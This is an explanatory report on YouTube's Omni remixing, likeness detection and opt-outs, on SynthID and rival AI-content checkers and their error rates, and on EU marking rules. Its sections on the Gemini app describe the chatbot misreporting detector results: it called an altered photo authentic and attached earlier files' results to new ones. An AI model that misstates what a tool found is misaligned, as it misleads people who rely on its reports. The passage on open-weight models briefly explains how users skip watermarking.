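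Outsiders could get some evidence of whether YouTube reads the SynthID watermark by uploading Omni clips without metadata or disclosure and counting how many are labelled. They would need a comparison group of equally realistic clips from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, since a classifier could flag both. If YouTube labelled far more of the Omni clips, it would probably be reading the watermark.

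Even if YouTube does read SynthID, it has good reason not to make every resulting label permanent. The watermark doesn't show how much the AI changed, and YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose minor edits. A creator who used a Google tool only to sharpen a shot could get the same watermark as someone who used one to add a flood. A removable label, or a manual review when the creator objects, would be fairer.

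### How likeness detection works

AI labels are meant for viewers and don't help the baker find videos of herself. YouTube has a separate tool for that, likeness detection, which searches new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. It developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency. YouTube first offered it to selected creators, then to a first wave of Partner Programme members in October 2025, and then to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

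YouTube opened its deepfake detection to all creators aged 18 and over in May, just as it launched Omni remixing. On 8 December it let anyone with a YouTube account enrol through the mobile app, as Bell reported in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* (2026). This is a big change for people like the baker's customers, who may appear in other people's videos but never post their own.

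To enrol, a creator submits a government-issued photo ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube then uses that video and images from the creator's uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of their face. It compares each new video on the platform with the template once and lists possible matches for the creator to review. The creator can find the most urgent ones by filtering by views or channel size.

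YouTube asks for stronger proof of identity from people who want to find fakes of themselves than from people who want to make an avatar. The ID requirement is sensible because an impostor who enrolled with someone else's face could try to get that person's real videos taken down. But people then have to give Google more personal data to protect themselves from a tool that Google provides.

YouTube keeps the person's selfie video, full name and template for up to three years after they last sign in, and deletes this data if they turn the feature off. It doesn't use the data to train Google's generative models without consent. People can separately agree to let YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve likeness detection.

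The biggest practical weakness is that YouTube doesn't search videos uploaded before a person enrols. If the baker hears about the flood clip from a customer and enrols that evening, the tool won't find that clip, though it could find later copies. People have to enrol before anyone targets them, and most have no reason to expect to be targeted.

YouTube warns that the tool may also list real footage, such as clips from a creator's own Shorts on someone else's channel. This suggests that the software is better at recognising a face than at telling whether AI has altered it. YouTube calls the feature experimental, and its help page gives no figures for how many fakes it finds or misses.

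Likeness detection also works only if the person's face remains in the video. If the remixer replaced the baker with himself and kept her stall, her movements and her market square, the tool would have no image of her face to match. She would have to rely on YouTube's remix notifications and her control over the original.

### Removal requests, blocks and parody

When the baker finds the flood clip in her list, she can request its removal as a privacy violation, make a copyright request if it uses her own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. YouTube considers several factors when deciding whether to remove a reported video, including whether it is parody or satire, so a sketch that puts the mayor in a dinghy might stay up even if the mayor objects.

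A stronger option arrived in August 2026. A match can now lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* reported that a representative can file a claim on someone's behalf, and that the uploader can see who filed it. According to Rijo, the uploader can dispute it on four grounds:

- The person gave explicit consent.
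- The video is parody or satire, or is in the public interest.
- AI did not make or alter the content.
- The claimed content doesn't appear in the video.

A claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel. An AI label is no defence against a claim, because YouTube says it does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission". The flood clip could therefore be honestly labelled and still misuse the baker's face.

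The consent ground would also help someone like the developer whose licensed celebrity photo Google Cloud rejected, because on YouTube they could at least point to the contract after the fact.

The difficult cases will be satire and news. A politician's staff could file a claim against an unflattering AI sketch the day before a televised debate, and by the time a dispute succeeded, the sketch would have lost most of its relevance. But if YouTube left every video up until the dispute was over, a convincing fake confession could reach millions of people first. The four categories give uploaders grounds for a dispute, but they don't settle whether YouTube should risk suppressing legitimate satire or letting a harmful fake spread.

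### Voices and people who haven't enrolled

Likeness detection at first searched only for faces. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube was adding voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. Stout reported in October that the change for speaking voices would come later in the year. If voice only supports face matching, as these descriptions suggest, the tool would probably miss a fake phone call in the baker's voice with no picture of her.

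Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December that YouTube was starting to use a separate tool to search for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The artist can then ask for removal or leave the video up. If someone clones a private person's speaking voice, that person still has to find the video and report it.

YouTube cannot identify people who haven't enrolled. Its software detects every face in a new video, including children's, to look for matches, but YouTube says it discards the data for any face that doesn't match an enrolled person. This is good for privacy, because the alternative would be a face-recognition database of everyone who appears on YouTube, but it also means that people who haven't enrolled get no alerts.

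People who find AI-generated videos that look like them can use YouTube's privacy complaint process. According to Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You*, the person must be uniquely identifiable in the video and must usually file the complaint themselves. Exceptions include children, vulnerable adults and people without internet access. YouTube notifies the uploader, who has 48 hours to respond.

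This process matters most for teenagers, who could not enrol under the rules for creators. If someone at school makes a humiliating video of a 15-year-old girl, she or her parents have to find and report it. Two days is also a long time for such a video to circulate in one school.

Tubefilter compares likeness detection to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material, and argues that likeness detection allows YouTube to release tools as bold as Omni. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows the argument's weakness. Film studios and record labels know they own valuable material and have staff to register it, while most people who could appear in an Omni video have never heard of likeness detection.

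### The dispute over consent

Many creators objected that YouTube made their Shorts available for AI remixing without asking them first. Donatas Smailys, who runs the creator marketing platform Billo, told Digiday that if creators have to opt out, "that's not consent". He argued that remixing a person's likeness without explicit permission destroys the trust between creators and their audiences.

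Jonathan Chanti of the talent company Reign Maker Group thought remixes could give creators' work a longer life and a wider audience, but he also warned about misinformation and conflicts with sponsors. If the baker had a contract with a flour company, for instance, a remix could put a competitor's bag on her stall. Digiday also suggested that viewers might watch the remix and never follow the link to the original.

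Remixers may face risks too. Frank Poe, a lawyer for creators, said people who use Gemini can't be sure the result is free of others' copyright claims, and that Google offers them no protection if it isn't. Lily Comba, who runs the influencer marketing agency Superbloom, was more worried that AI content would flood the market and make creators less effective for advertisers.

Jacquie Kostuk of the advertising agency FUSE Create defended the feature as a "controlled, attribution-safe wrapper" for generative AI. Remixing inside YouTube does give the baker a link, a notification and a way to delete the result, and she gets none of these if someone records her Short from a screen and alters it in another company's app. That supports having a controlled tool, but YouTube could limit the tool to Shorts whose creators have agreed.

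YouTube did not respond to Digiday's request for comment. YouTube said in its launch post that creators are "always in control of their content" and can opt out of visual remixing at any time. PPC Land reported that YouTube also told creators, in a post for its user community, that they decide how others use their work.

### How creators can opt out

Creators can turn off remixing in bulk for Shorts they have already published, according to YouTube's help page and its community post at launch. Digiday's report that creators appeared to have to turn it off separately for every Short is wrong for those videos.

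PiunikaWeb's *How to disable YouTube Shorts AI Reimagine* (2026), published two weeks before Omni arrived, describes the steps. The creator opens YouTube Studio, the site for managing a channel, on a computer. She selects her Shorts, clicks Edit, chooses to allow only audio remixing and confirms the update. For a single Short, the same option is in the video's detailed settings under "Shorts remixing".

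But PiunikaWeb also found no single setting that turns remixing off for both existing and future videos. Creators who have protected their whole back catalogue must still change the setting on each new upload, and any Short they forget is open to remixing. The critics were therefore right about the underlying problem, although they were wrong about the amount of work for old videos.

Large rights holders can restrict remixing more easily. Companies that use YouTube Studio Content Manager, a tool for partners with large catalogues, can ask their contact at YouTube to restrict it for all their videos. They can also block audio remixes of their Shorts, which ordinary creators can't. It's hard to see why ordinary creators shouldn't also be able to restrict remixing for all their videos at once, since YouTube has evidently built a way to do it.

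The opt-out setting also covers more than AI remixes. When YouTube tested AI remixes in February, opting out of them also blocked traditional remixes, 9to5Google reported. YouTube's help pages suggest this is still the case, because the option they describe allows only audio remixing, which rules out every kind of video remix. PPC Land, however, thought in May that YouTube had separated AI remixes from traditional ones. YouTube's *Get Started with Shorts templates* also tells creators to opt out of Shorts remixing if they don't want others to use their Shorts as templates.

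This means some creators lose useful remixes when they opt out. Suppose customers film themselves reacting to the baker's Shorts, and these videos bring new viewers to her channel. She can't allow them while refusing AI versions of her face. A separate switch for AI would let her do both, and YouTube could also see how many creators object to AI rather than to remixing in general.

Opting out removes existing video remixes of a Short as well as blocking new ones. If the baker turns off video remixing after the flood clip appears, YouTube deletes the clip and emails the person who made it. She doesn't have to show that the clip is false or harmful, so this is probably quicker than a privacy complaint. But YouTube also deletes every other video remix of that Short, including the friendly reactions, and it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

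Only an avatar's owner can use it to create original videos, but other people can remix any Short she publishes with it unless she opts out. Deleting the avatar later doesn't remove the remixes.

Only the uploader of a Short can turn off remixing, and YouTube sends remix notifications to the uploader, not to other people in the video, such as a customer filmed in a bakery. If someone uses Omni to show that customer stealing a loaf, he can ask the uploader to opt out, file a privacy complaint, or rely on likeness detection if he enrolled before the video went up.

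## How people check a video and what the answer means

A viewer who gets the flood clip in a group chat doesn't have YouTube's AI label or the link to the original Short, so she has to check the file herself. Google lets the public check for a SynthID watermark in four places: the Gemini app, Google Search, Chrome and the SynthID Detector website. For a video, she should use the Gemini app or the website, because Search and Chrome probably check only images.

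### The Gemini app

The user signs in, uploads the clip and asks whether Google AI created or edited it. Google launched this check for images on 20 November 2025 and, as Rijo notes, added video in December. The video check works in every language and country the app supports, according to Google's announcement.

Google limits files to 100 MB and videos to less than 90 seconds, according to its help page. Users can check about ten videos a day, totaling up to five minutes. That is enough for ten-second Omni clips, but Shorts can run for three minutes. A user would have to cut a three-minute Short into at least three pieces, and checking them all would leave two minutes of the daily allowance, too little for a second Short of that length.

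Gemini recognises SynthID only in media from Google's own tools. It also reads Content Credentials, but in August 2026 it could do so only on the web and on Android phones, with iPhone support to follow.

### Search and Chrome

In Search, people can ask "Is this made with AI?" about a picture through Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode, the chatbot version of Search. In Chrome, they can select or circle an image on a web page and ask Gemini the same question in a side panel (Weatherbed, 2026, *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone*, The Verge). This is much less work than saving a file and uploading it elsewhere. Google had promised the Chrome check within weeks of I/O, but Indicator reported that it was already working the week of I/O.

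The sources disagree about whether these checks cover video. Weatherbed wrote that Search and Chrome handled only images "for now" and that Google planned to add other types later. In its announcement, Google described learning about "an image's origin". But Indicator listed images, video and audio for all the new tools, and Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) said in an item about Omni videos that readers could verify content through the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome and Search.

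Weatherbed's account is the most convincing because she alone specifies what the new checks couldn't yet do, and she had spoken to Pushmeet Kohli, the Google DeepMind vice president behind many of the SynthID announcements. The prompt Indicator shares with investigators uses the Chrome check only for images. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* reports that Google is bringing Gemini's image, video and audio checks to both products, but its only example is a photo. Google's list item is harder to dismiss, though Google could easily have left the difference out of a single promotional line. Google may have added video since May, but its October announcement doesn't mention it.

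A viewer could check a still from the flood clip. EBU Spotlight reports that journalists have tried this with videos from OpenAI's tools, because OpenAI's checker didn't accept video. A positive result would be useful, but a negative one would mean even less than usual. The decoder would have only one frame instead of 240, and Google hasn't said whether its image check can read the watermark in a video frame.

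### The SynthID Detector website

When Google introduced the website in May 2025, early testers could use it, and journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. Google said broader access would come later. But a year later, Kohli told Weatherbed that Google had scrapped plans to launch a dedicated portal. Weatherbed pointed out that people would have to use Google's AI products to identify the output of Google's AI, which might annoy anyone who wants to avoid generative AI.

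A later version of The Verge's article reported that Google had scrapped the portal itself. But the fact-checking site Lead Stories still described a test version with a waiting list in July, and EBU Spotlight listed the portal among the available tools after the summer. Google more likely dropped the public launch, kept the site running for testers, and then changed its mind.

Kohli announced the site's opening on 7 October 2026, though Rijo dates the opening to 6 October. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented the site as a standalone platform for media from Google and its partners. *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) reproduced Google's text, which describes the change as an expansion of the previous year's test.

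The site accepts 20 file formats, including MP4, MOV and WEBM for video, according to Rijo. Google deletes each upload once the result is ready but keeps a digital signature of the file for 24 hours, which could matter to a reporter with confidential footage. The public version does not accept text, although the 2025 version was meant to check it.

Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a Google representative confirmed there were no other options. Simons would have liked an ordinary email login, which seems reasonable because some of the people most suspicious of AI companies will not want an account with one.

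| | Gemini app | Search and Chrome | SynthID Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Images, video and audio | Images; video unconfirmed | Images, video and audio |
| File limits | 100 MB; video under 90 seconds, audio under an hour | None in Google's announcement | 20 accepted formats |
| Daily limits | About 10 checks of each type, with at most 5 minutes of video and 3 hours of audio | None in Google's announcement | Daily limits, and no bulk checking by software |
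| Sign-in | Personal Google account or eligible Workspace account | No rule in Google's announcement | Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Availability | All languages and countries of the app | Search from 19 May 2026, Chrome soon after | Worldwide from 7 October 2026, in English |

By October, the checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome were handling more than a million requests a day, according to Google. In May, Google had reported 50 million checks, an average of roughly 280,000 a day since image checking launched, so use had probably grown several times over. Some of that growth must come from adding Search and Chrome, and Google doesn't say how many requests concern videos.

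### What a positive result means

A positive result means that the decoder found a SynthID watermark in the copy it checked. Google says on its help page that this means its AI models generated or edited "all or part" of the image or video.

The wording in Google's tools isn't always this careful. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the website's result for a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich: "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI." Someone who got that message for the flood clip could reasonably conclude that the whole scene was invented. The site's FAQ is more accurate, since it says AI "likely edited or generated" the file.

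For video, both Gemini and the website list the segments where the decoder found the watermark. Suppose a one-minute news report includes the flood clip between the 20th and 30th seconds. If the result listed that segment, the viewer would know to examine the flood and not the presenter. But Google warns that the watermark may not be present throughout a segment that Gemini lists, so the segment could include the presenter too. The segments also don't show where in the frame the AI made changes, so the viewer still can't tell the false water from the real square.

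A watermark found only in the audio is harder to interpret. In a video of a politician's speech, it may mean that the voice is fake or just that somebody added AI-generated music, so the viewer has to listen to the watermarked segment to judge which is more likely.

Google concedes on the website that the system can also flag content that never had a watermark "in very rare cases". The politicians' images that Full Fact investigated may be examples.

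Gemini can also answer that the result is unclear. The website offers only "detected" and "not detected", and it answers "not detected" when it finds no confident signal. The same badly compressed copy of the flood clip might therefore get "unclear" in Gemini and "not detected" on the website. An unclear answer is a good reason to look for a better copy, preferably the earliest upload, because Google advises users of the website to check the highest-quality file they can find.

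### What a negative result means

Google's help page for the Gemini app contradicts itself about what a negative result means. It says that if the check finds no SynthID watermark, the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's AI could have made it. Further down, it says that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations, and that a small edit may not carry a detectable one.

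The first statement would be true only if every copy of every file from Google's AI kept a readable watermark. The decoder examines the copy it is given and can't distinguish a clip that never had a watermark from one that has lost it. The website has better wording, which Rijo summarizes as saying that no watermark "does not entirely rule out" AI generation or manipulation. Gemini could accurately report that the decoder found no readable SynthID watermark from Google's tools in this copy.

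The bad wording makes a screenshot of a negative result more convincing as false proof that a video is real. Even if the message were right that Google's AI didn't make the video, another company's generator could have. In a small test by eWeek, Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's model but didn't detect one from another company.

### A million clips

The difference between the two results is easier to see with numbers. Suppose people check 1,000,000 clips:

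- 50,000 carry a SynthID watermark.
- 200,000 come from AI tools that don't add one.
- 750,000 come from cameras, with no AI involved.

Google hasn't published the decoder's detection rate or false-positive rate for video. For illustration only, we can assume that it recognises 90% of watermarked clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Watermark detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
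| AI clips with SynthID | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| AI clips without SynthID | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |
| Camera clips | 750 | 749,250 | 750,000 |
| Total | 45,950 | 954,050 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 45,950 positive results, 45,000 are correct and 950 are false:

$$\frac{45{,}000}{45{,}950} \approx 98\%$$

A viewer who gets a positive result can therefore be fairly confident in it. But among the clips with a negative result, 204,800 are still AI-made, because the decoder missed 5,000 watermarks and 199,800 clips never had one:

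$$\frac{204{,}800}{954{,}050} \approx 21\%$$

Twenty-five percent of the clips are AI-made. A negative result lowers the chance that a clip is AI-made only to about 21%, so a viewer learns very little from it. Even if the decoder recognised every watermarked clip, that figure would still be about 21%, because nearly all the AI-made clips that test negative come from tools that don't use SynthID.

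She learns much more from a negative result about whether the clip came from a tool that uses SynthID, because the chance of that falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Google's statement on the help page therefore looks nearly right, but only for this mix of clips. People often check a clip because something about it already suggests AI. Suppose half of a set of 2,000 suspicious clips carry the watermark. The decoder would miss 100 of the 1,000 watermarked clips and correctly pass 999 of the others, so about one negative result in eleven would be wrong.

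Confidence in a positive result depends mainly on the false positive rate. If the decoder recognised only half of the watermarked clips, 96% of its positive results would still be correct. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked clips instead of 0.1%, it would produce 9,500 false positives, and only about 83% of its positive results would be correct. Of the figures Google hasn't published, the false positive rate matters most to someone deciding whether to accuse a stranger of posting a fake.

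### Three answers about one White House photo

The calculation assumes that the user sees what the decoder found. In the Gemini app, a chatbot reports the result, and it has sometimes reported it badly.

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota, weeping during her arrest. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a version of the same scene less than an hour earlier in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how the site used Gemini to check whether someone had altered the picture with Google's AI.

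The journalists uploaded three files: the White House picture, a copy they had cropped and re-encoded to test whether the watermark would survive, and Noem's version. Gemini answered, based on SynthID, that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of each copy of the White House picture. It described Noem's version as apparently the original. The Intercept published the finding.

Google then told The Intercept that it couldn't reproduce the result, and asked for the files. When the journalists repeated the check, Gemini didn't mention SynthID. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version. Less than an hour later they tried again, and Gemini replied that according to SynthID the picture was "not made with Google AI", but that another company's AI might have been involved.

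Google's press office kept asking for the exact wording of the original question, which The Intercept hadn't saved. The journalists gave Google the files and information about the prompt so that it could look up the queries in its logs. A spokesperson first said Google was trying to understand the discrepancy and eventually wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The Intercept changed the headline and text of its original story, *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), two days after publishing it.

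The picture was almost certainly false. Levy Armstrong's lawyer was at the arrest and said she wasn't crying, and the White House answered questions by saying "the memes will continue". Gemini's answer that the photograph was authentic was therefore wrong, whatever the decoder had detected. It is still unknown whether Google's AI made the change.

As The Intercept points out, the decoder may have reported a watermark that wasn't there, or later checks may have missed a real one. Gemini might also have written its original answer without a valid decoder result. It had two versions of the same scene, so it could have identified the altered one by comparing them and then attributed the conclusion to SynthID. Google's failure to reproduce the result with the same files is some evidence against a readable watermark, because a decoder should normally give the same file the same score each time.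 Only Google's logs could show what happened, and Google hasn't published them.

At the time, the public could check a video only through the chatbot. Today, anyone with the same problem can upload the file to the SynthID Detector.

### Lead Stories finds a repeatable fault

In July 2026, Lead Stories ran a better-controlled test after Gemini gave it conflicting answers about a video. Schenk explains in *Warning* that the team made its own material, so it knew the right answers in advance. It used Gemini to create a picture of a confused robot and turn it into a short video. For comparison, it took a photo and a video of a confused fact-checker with a phone.

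The team opened four separate chats and uploaded two files in each, one after the other, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark:

| File uploaded first | File uploaded next | Gemini's answer about the next file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photo | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

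In every chat, Gemini repeated the result for the first file the team had uploaded. Colleagues got the same pattern with other pictures and videos. This happened even when the type of media changed. After checking a photo without a watermark, Gemini reported that an AI video had none either.

Four chats are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are enough to show a consistent fault, especially since colleagues could reproduce it. Gemini gave the right answer about the first file in each chat, so the decoder seemed to work. A notice that Gemini was contacting a detection tool appeared after every question, including those it got wrong. Schenk therefore suspected that Gemini confused the results somewhere between calling the detector and writing its answer.

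On 16 July, a Google representative told Lead Stories that the company had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Until then, Schenk had advised people to start a new chat for each file. Doing so is still sensible, because it takes almost no effort and rules out confusion from earlier files.

The fault could have misled careful users more than casual ones. It wouldn't have affected someone who checked a single video, but a fact-checker who first uploaded a known AI clip to test the tool would then have got a false positive for any genuine video in the same chat.

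The same fault may not explain The Intercept's experience. Gemini apparently described the wrong version of the photo there too, but in its original answer it gave different results for different files in one chat, which doesn't match the pattern that Lead Stories found. Google has not connected the two cases.

### Why a chatbot adds errors

When someone checks a file through Gemini, the chatbot has to recognise that the question calls for the decoder, send the decoder the right file, match the result to that file and put the result into words. Each step can fail even if the decoder works correctly. The "authentic photograph" answer didn't mention SynthID, and in the Lead Stories tests Gemini attached an old result to a new file.

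When Google launched the image and video checks, it also said that Gemini would look for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to add context. Gemini might usefully point out that a street sign in the flood clip is gibberish, or explain to a worried neighbour what a negative result doesn't rule out. But the user may not be able to tell which part of the answer comes from the decoder. In its original answer to The Intercept, Gemini wrote that "technical markers" indicated the use of Google's AI "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark can't show what someone changed, so Gemini must have got that detail from somewhere else, probably by comparing the pictures.

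The wording of the question can make this worse. One question Google's help page suggests is "Is this a real video?", which no watermark decoder can answer, but a chatbot may answer it anyway. "Does this video have a SynthID watermark?" is a better question because it covers only what the decoder can detect.

Even rare mistakes by Gemini could make its positive results much less reliable than the decoder's. Google hasn't published a rate for these mistakes, so suppose for illustration that, in the example of a million clips, Gemini reports the opposite of the decoder's result in 1% of checks. It would then give about 44,600 correct positive results and 10,431 false ones, so 81% of its positive results would be right, compared with 98% for the decoder alone. Most clips have no watermark, so reversing even 1% of their negative results creates far more false positives than the decoder does.

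The SynthID Detector avoids these problems by showing the decoder's result directly, in fixed wording, so it is the better choice for anyone who plans to publish the answer and can use a site in English. Gemini is still useful for a quick check in other languages. A journalist who uses Gemini should save the file, the exact question and the full answer, because Google asked The Intercept for these when the results changed.

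## Which other companies mark their media, and what EU law requires

Unlike the Gemini app, the SynthID Detector website recognises watermarks from several companies besides Google. But many AI tools use a different watermark or none. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to mark what their AI systems produce, which could lead more of these tools to mark their output.

### Who has adopted SynthID

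The chipmaker NVIDIA was the first partner. Google announced in May 2025 that the two companies had begun using SynthID to mark videos from an online preview of Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for simulating physical scenes. A year later, Google said that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao, and the AI voice company ElevenLabs were also bringing SynthID to their content. Apple (2026) followed on 8 June.

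| Company | What carries SynthID, or will | Date | Does the SynthID Detector read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Video from the online preview of Cosmos | Early 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API; some audio | Images from 19 May 2026, audio from 31 July | Yes |
| Kakao | Google named no product | Announced 19 May 2026 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | Google named no product | Announced 19 May 2026 | Not listed |
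| Apple | Image Playground pictures and photos edited with Apple Intelligence | Announced 8 June 2026, due in autumn | "Soon" |

OpenAI's adoption of SynthID is the best documented. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the start dates. A picture made in ChatGPT in April 2026 has no SynthID watermark because OpenAI had not yet started adding them. Coverage can still vary by product, model and export method, according to the company's help page.

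ElevenLabs's status is less clear. Google still called it a partner in July, but in October Rijo found only the logos of Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao on the detector's front page. In November, Google DeepMind named the same four companies and said Apple would follow. ElevenLabs may not have started marking its audio, or Google may not have connected ElevenLabs's watermarks to the public site.

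Apart from Google, only NVIDIA is known to put SynthID on video. OpenAI's August table of marked content lists images and audio but not video. The website accepts video files, so a user could easily assume it recognises videos from any company whose logo it shows.

Apple plans to mark photos that people adjust with its AI tools as well as fully AI-generated pictures, which could change what a positive result usually means. One of these tools, Extend, fills in the missing corners when someone straightens a crooked horizon. If a resident photographs a real flood and straightens the picture this way, a checker that reads Apple's watermarks could correctly report that AI edited it. Neighbours who see only "AI detected" may decide that the flood is fake.

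Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos by October, up from 100 billion in May, and 240,000 years of audio, four times the May figure.

### Which tool reads whose marks

Companies that use SynthID can't necessarily detect it in each other's content. In late October, Google still told users that Gemini could recognise SynthID only in content from Google's own tools. In early December, OpenAI's checking page covered only OpenAI's own marks. Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, have separate checkers for their own watermarks.

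| Checker | Marks it looks for | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID watermarks; Content Credentials from supported products of any company | Images, video, audio |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI Verify | OpenAI's SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's checker | Meta's Content Seal watermark | Images, video, audio |
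| TikTok's checker | Invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata from ByteDance's tools | Images, video |

Google probably chose not to have Gemini check for its partners' watermarks. The website can already read them, and OpenAI's page shows that software can tell one company's SynthID watermark from another's. Until Gemini also checks for partners' watermarks, the same ChatGPT picture can test positive on the website and negative in the app.

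Content Credentials sometimes make up for this. OpenAI adds them to its images, and its products are certified as conforming to the C2PA standard, so Gemini should be able to identify an untouched ChatGPT picture from its metadata. A screenshot of the picture lacks that metadata, so the user needs the SynthID Detector or OpenAI's page to identify it.

OpenAI has offered developers API access to its checker since 31 July, so a newsroom or social platform could build the check into its own software.

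### Meta, ByteDance and tools that add nothing

Meta uses Content Seal to mark media from its AI tools, including its image model Muse Image. EBU Spotlight reports that Meta's public checker accepts a web address as well as a file, which helps when a user can't download a post. The checker limits videos to 50 MB, half of Google's limit in the Gemini app.

TikTok launched its checker over the summer with little publicity. It covers media that people made or edited with AI tools in TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit, all ByteDance products. CapCut matters most here because it is a popular video editor, and people may use it to edit fakes from other companies' generators before posting them on social media. TikTok warns that its checker can miss a file that has lost its metadata, has a degraded watermark or was made before the marks existed.

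The viewer with the flood clip doesn't know which tool made it, so she would need at least the SynthID Detector, Meta's checker and TikTok's checker to cover the watermarks described here. Few people will do that for a video in a group chat. Even if all three checks came back negative, the clip could still have come from a generator that adds no watermark.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many AI tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Marking its media gives a large company some protection for its reputation and lets it say it did its part when a fake spreads. But the maker of an app that undresses people in photos has nothing to gain from a mark that helps victims trace the picture.

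### Why people can leave the watermark out

Google can promise a watermark on every Omni video because Omni runs on Google's servers. Users send a prompt and receive only the finished file, so they can't get the video before SynthID marks it.

The developer of an openly released model publishes its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. Whoever runs the model controls every step, so they can skip a separate program that adds a watermark after generation. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with a sample script that added an invisible watermark this way, and users could stop it by deleting a line of code.

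The same NVIDIA Cosmos model can produce both marked and unmarked video. Google's 2025 announcement describes SynthID on the preview that NVIDIA runs online, but developers can also download Cosmos models and run them without adding the watermark. Google's 2026 announcement refers more loosely to marking "AI-generated video from their Cosmos world foundation models", which may overstate the coverage.

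Marking during generation helps only in some designs. If the watermark depends on a secret pattern in the starting noise, the user can avoid it by supplying ordinary noise. A developer can instead train the model to watermark everything it produces, which leaves no separate step to skip. Someone with the weights can still train the model further until the watermark weakens or disappears, but this takes more skill than deleting a line of code, so the design would still stop many casual users from removing the watermark.

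DeepMind's case for marking finished pictures therefore depends partly on Google keeping its generators private. That is a reasonable choice for Omni, but an encoder like SynthID's offers much less protection for a company that wants to publish its model.

### Classifiers from Google and NVIDIA

Unmarked files can only be checked automatically with a classifier, such as Google's AI Content Detection API, which is meant to cover other companies' models as well as Google's. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* explains that a customer sends a JPEG, PNG or WebP image to the service, where several machine-learning models examine it for pixel flaws, unusual noise and "spectral anomalies". The service combines their findings into one response, and Google does not keep the image.

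These traces are by-products of how a picture was made, unlike a watermark, which a developer adds to help people check the picture. A camera sensor leaves a fine grain that a generated picture may lack. Some generators build a small picture and enlarge it, which can leave faint repeating patterns that software can detect in the image's frequency spectrum. Future generators may not leave these traces.

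That makes accuracy figures essential, but Google gave none in its announcement or its explanation of how the API works. Google suggests using the API to label fake media and prevent insurance fraud, among other things. If it wrongly flagged 2% of genuine photos, an insurer that checked one photo from each of 100,000 honest claims would end up suspecting 2,000 honest customers. The insurer could use the result to decide which claims to examine more closely, but refusing a claim on that basis alone would be unfair.

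The API is in private preview, so ordinary users can't try it and organisations have to request access. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap, Fox Sport and Canva among the early partners. The service takes only still images, so partners would have to extract frames from an Omni video before checking it.

NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector works only on video. It looks for statistical traces and frequency patterns, and returns a score for each frame plus a probability that the whole video is synthetic. NVIDIA built it for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and hopes it will eventually work on live streams. The full service isn't open to the public, but anyone can try a demo with files of up to 100 MB.

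The scores for individual frames could help an editor find a short AI shot in a long report. They would help less with the flood clip, where every frame shows fake water in a real square.

NVIDIA says the traces survive compression and re-encoding. EBU Spotlight had "mixed results" with the demonstration and found it could be slow, but didn't publish the number of videos or the errors, so its results aren't enough to judge the detector. They do suggest that a newsroom should test the detector on its own footage, including compressed phone videos, before relying on it.

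### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its transparency rules apply from 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the EU market, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

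SynthID watermarks and C2PA records are machine-readable. Gemini's sparkle logo is meant for people to see, so turning it off doesn't put Google in breach of this paragraph as long as the invisible marks stay.

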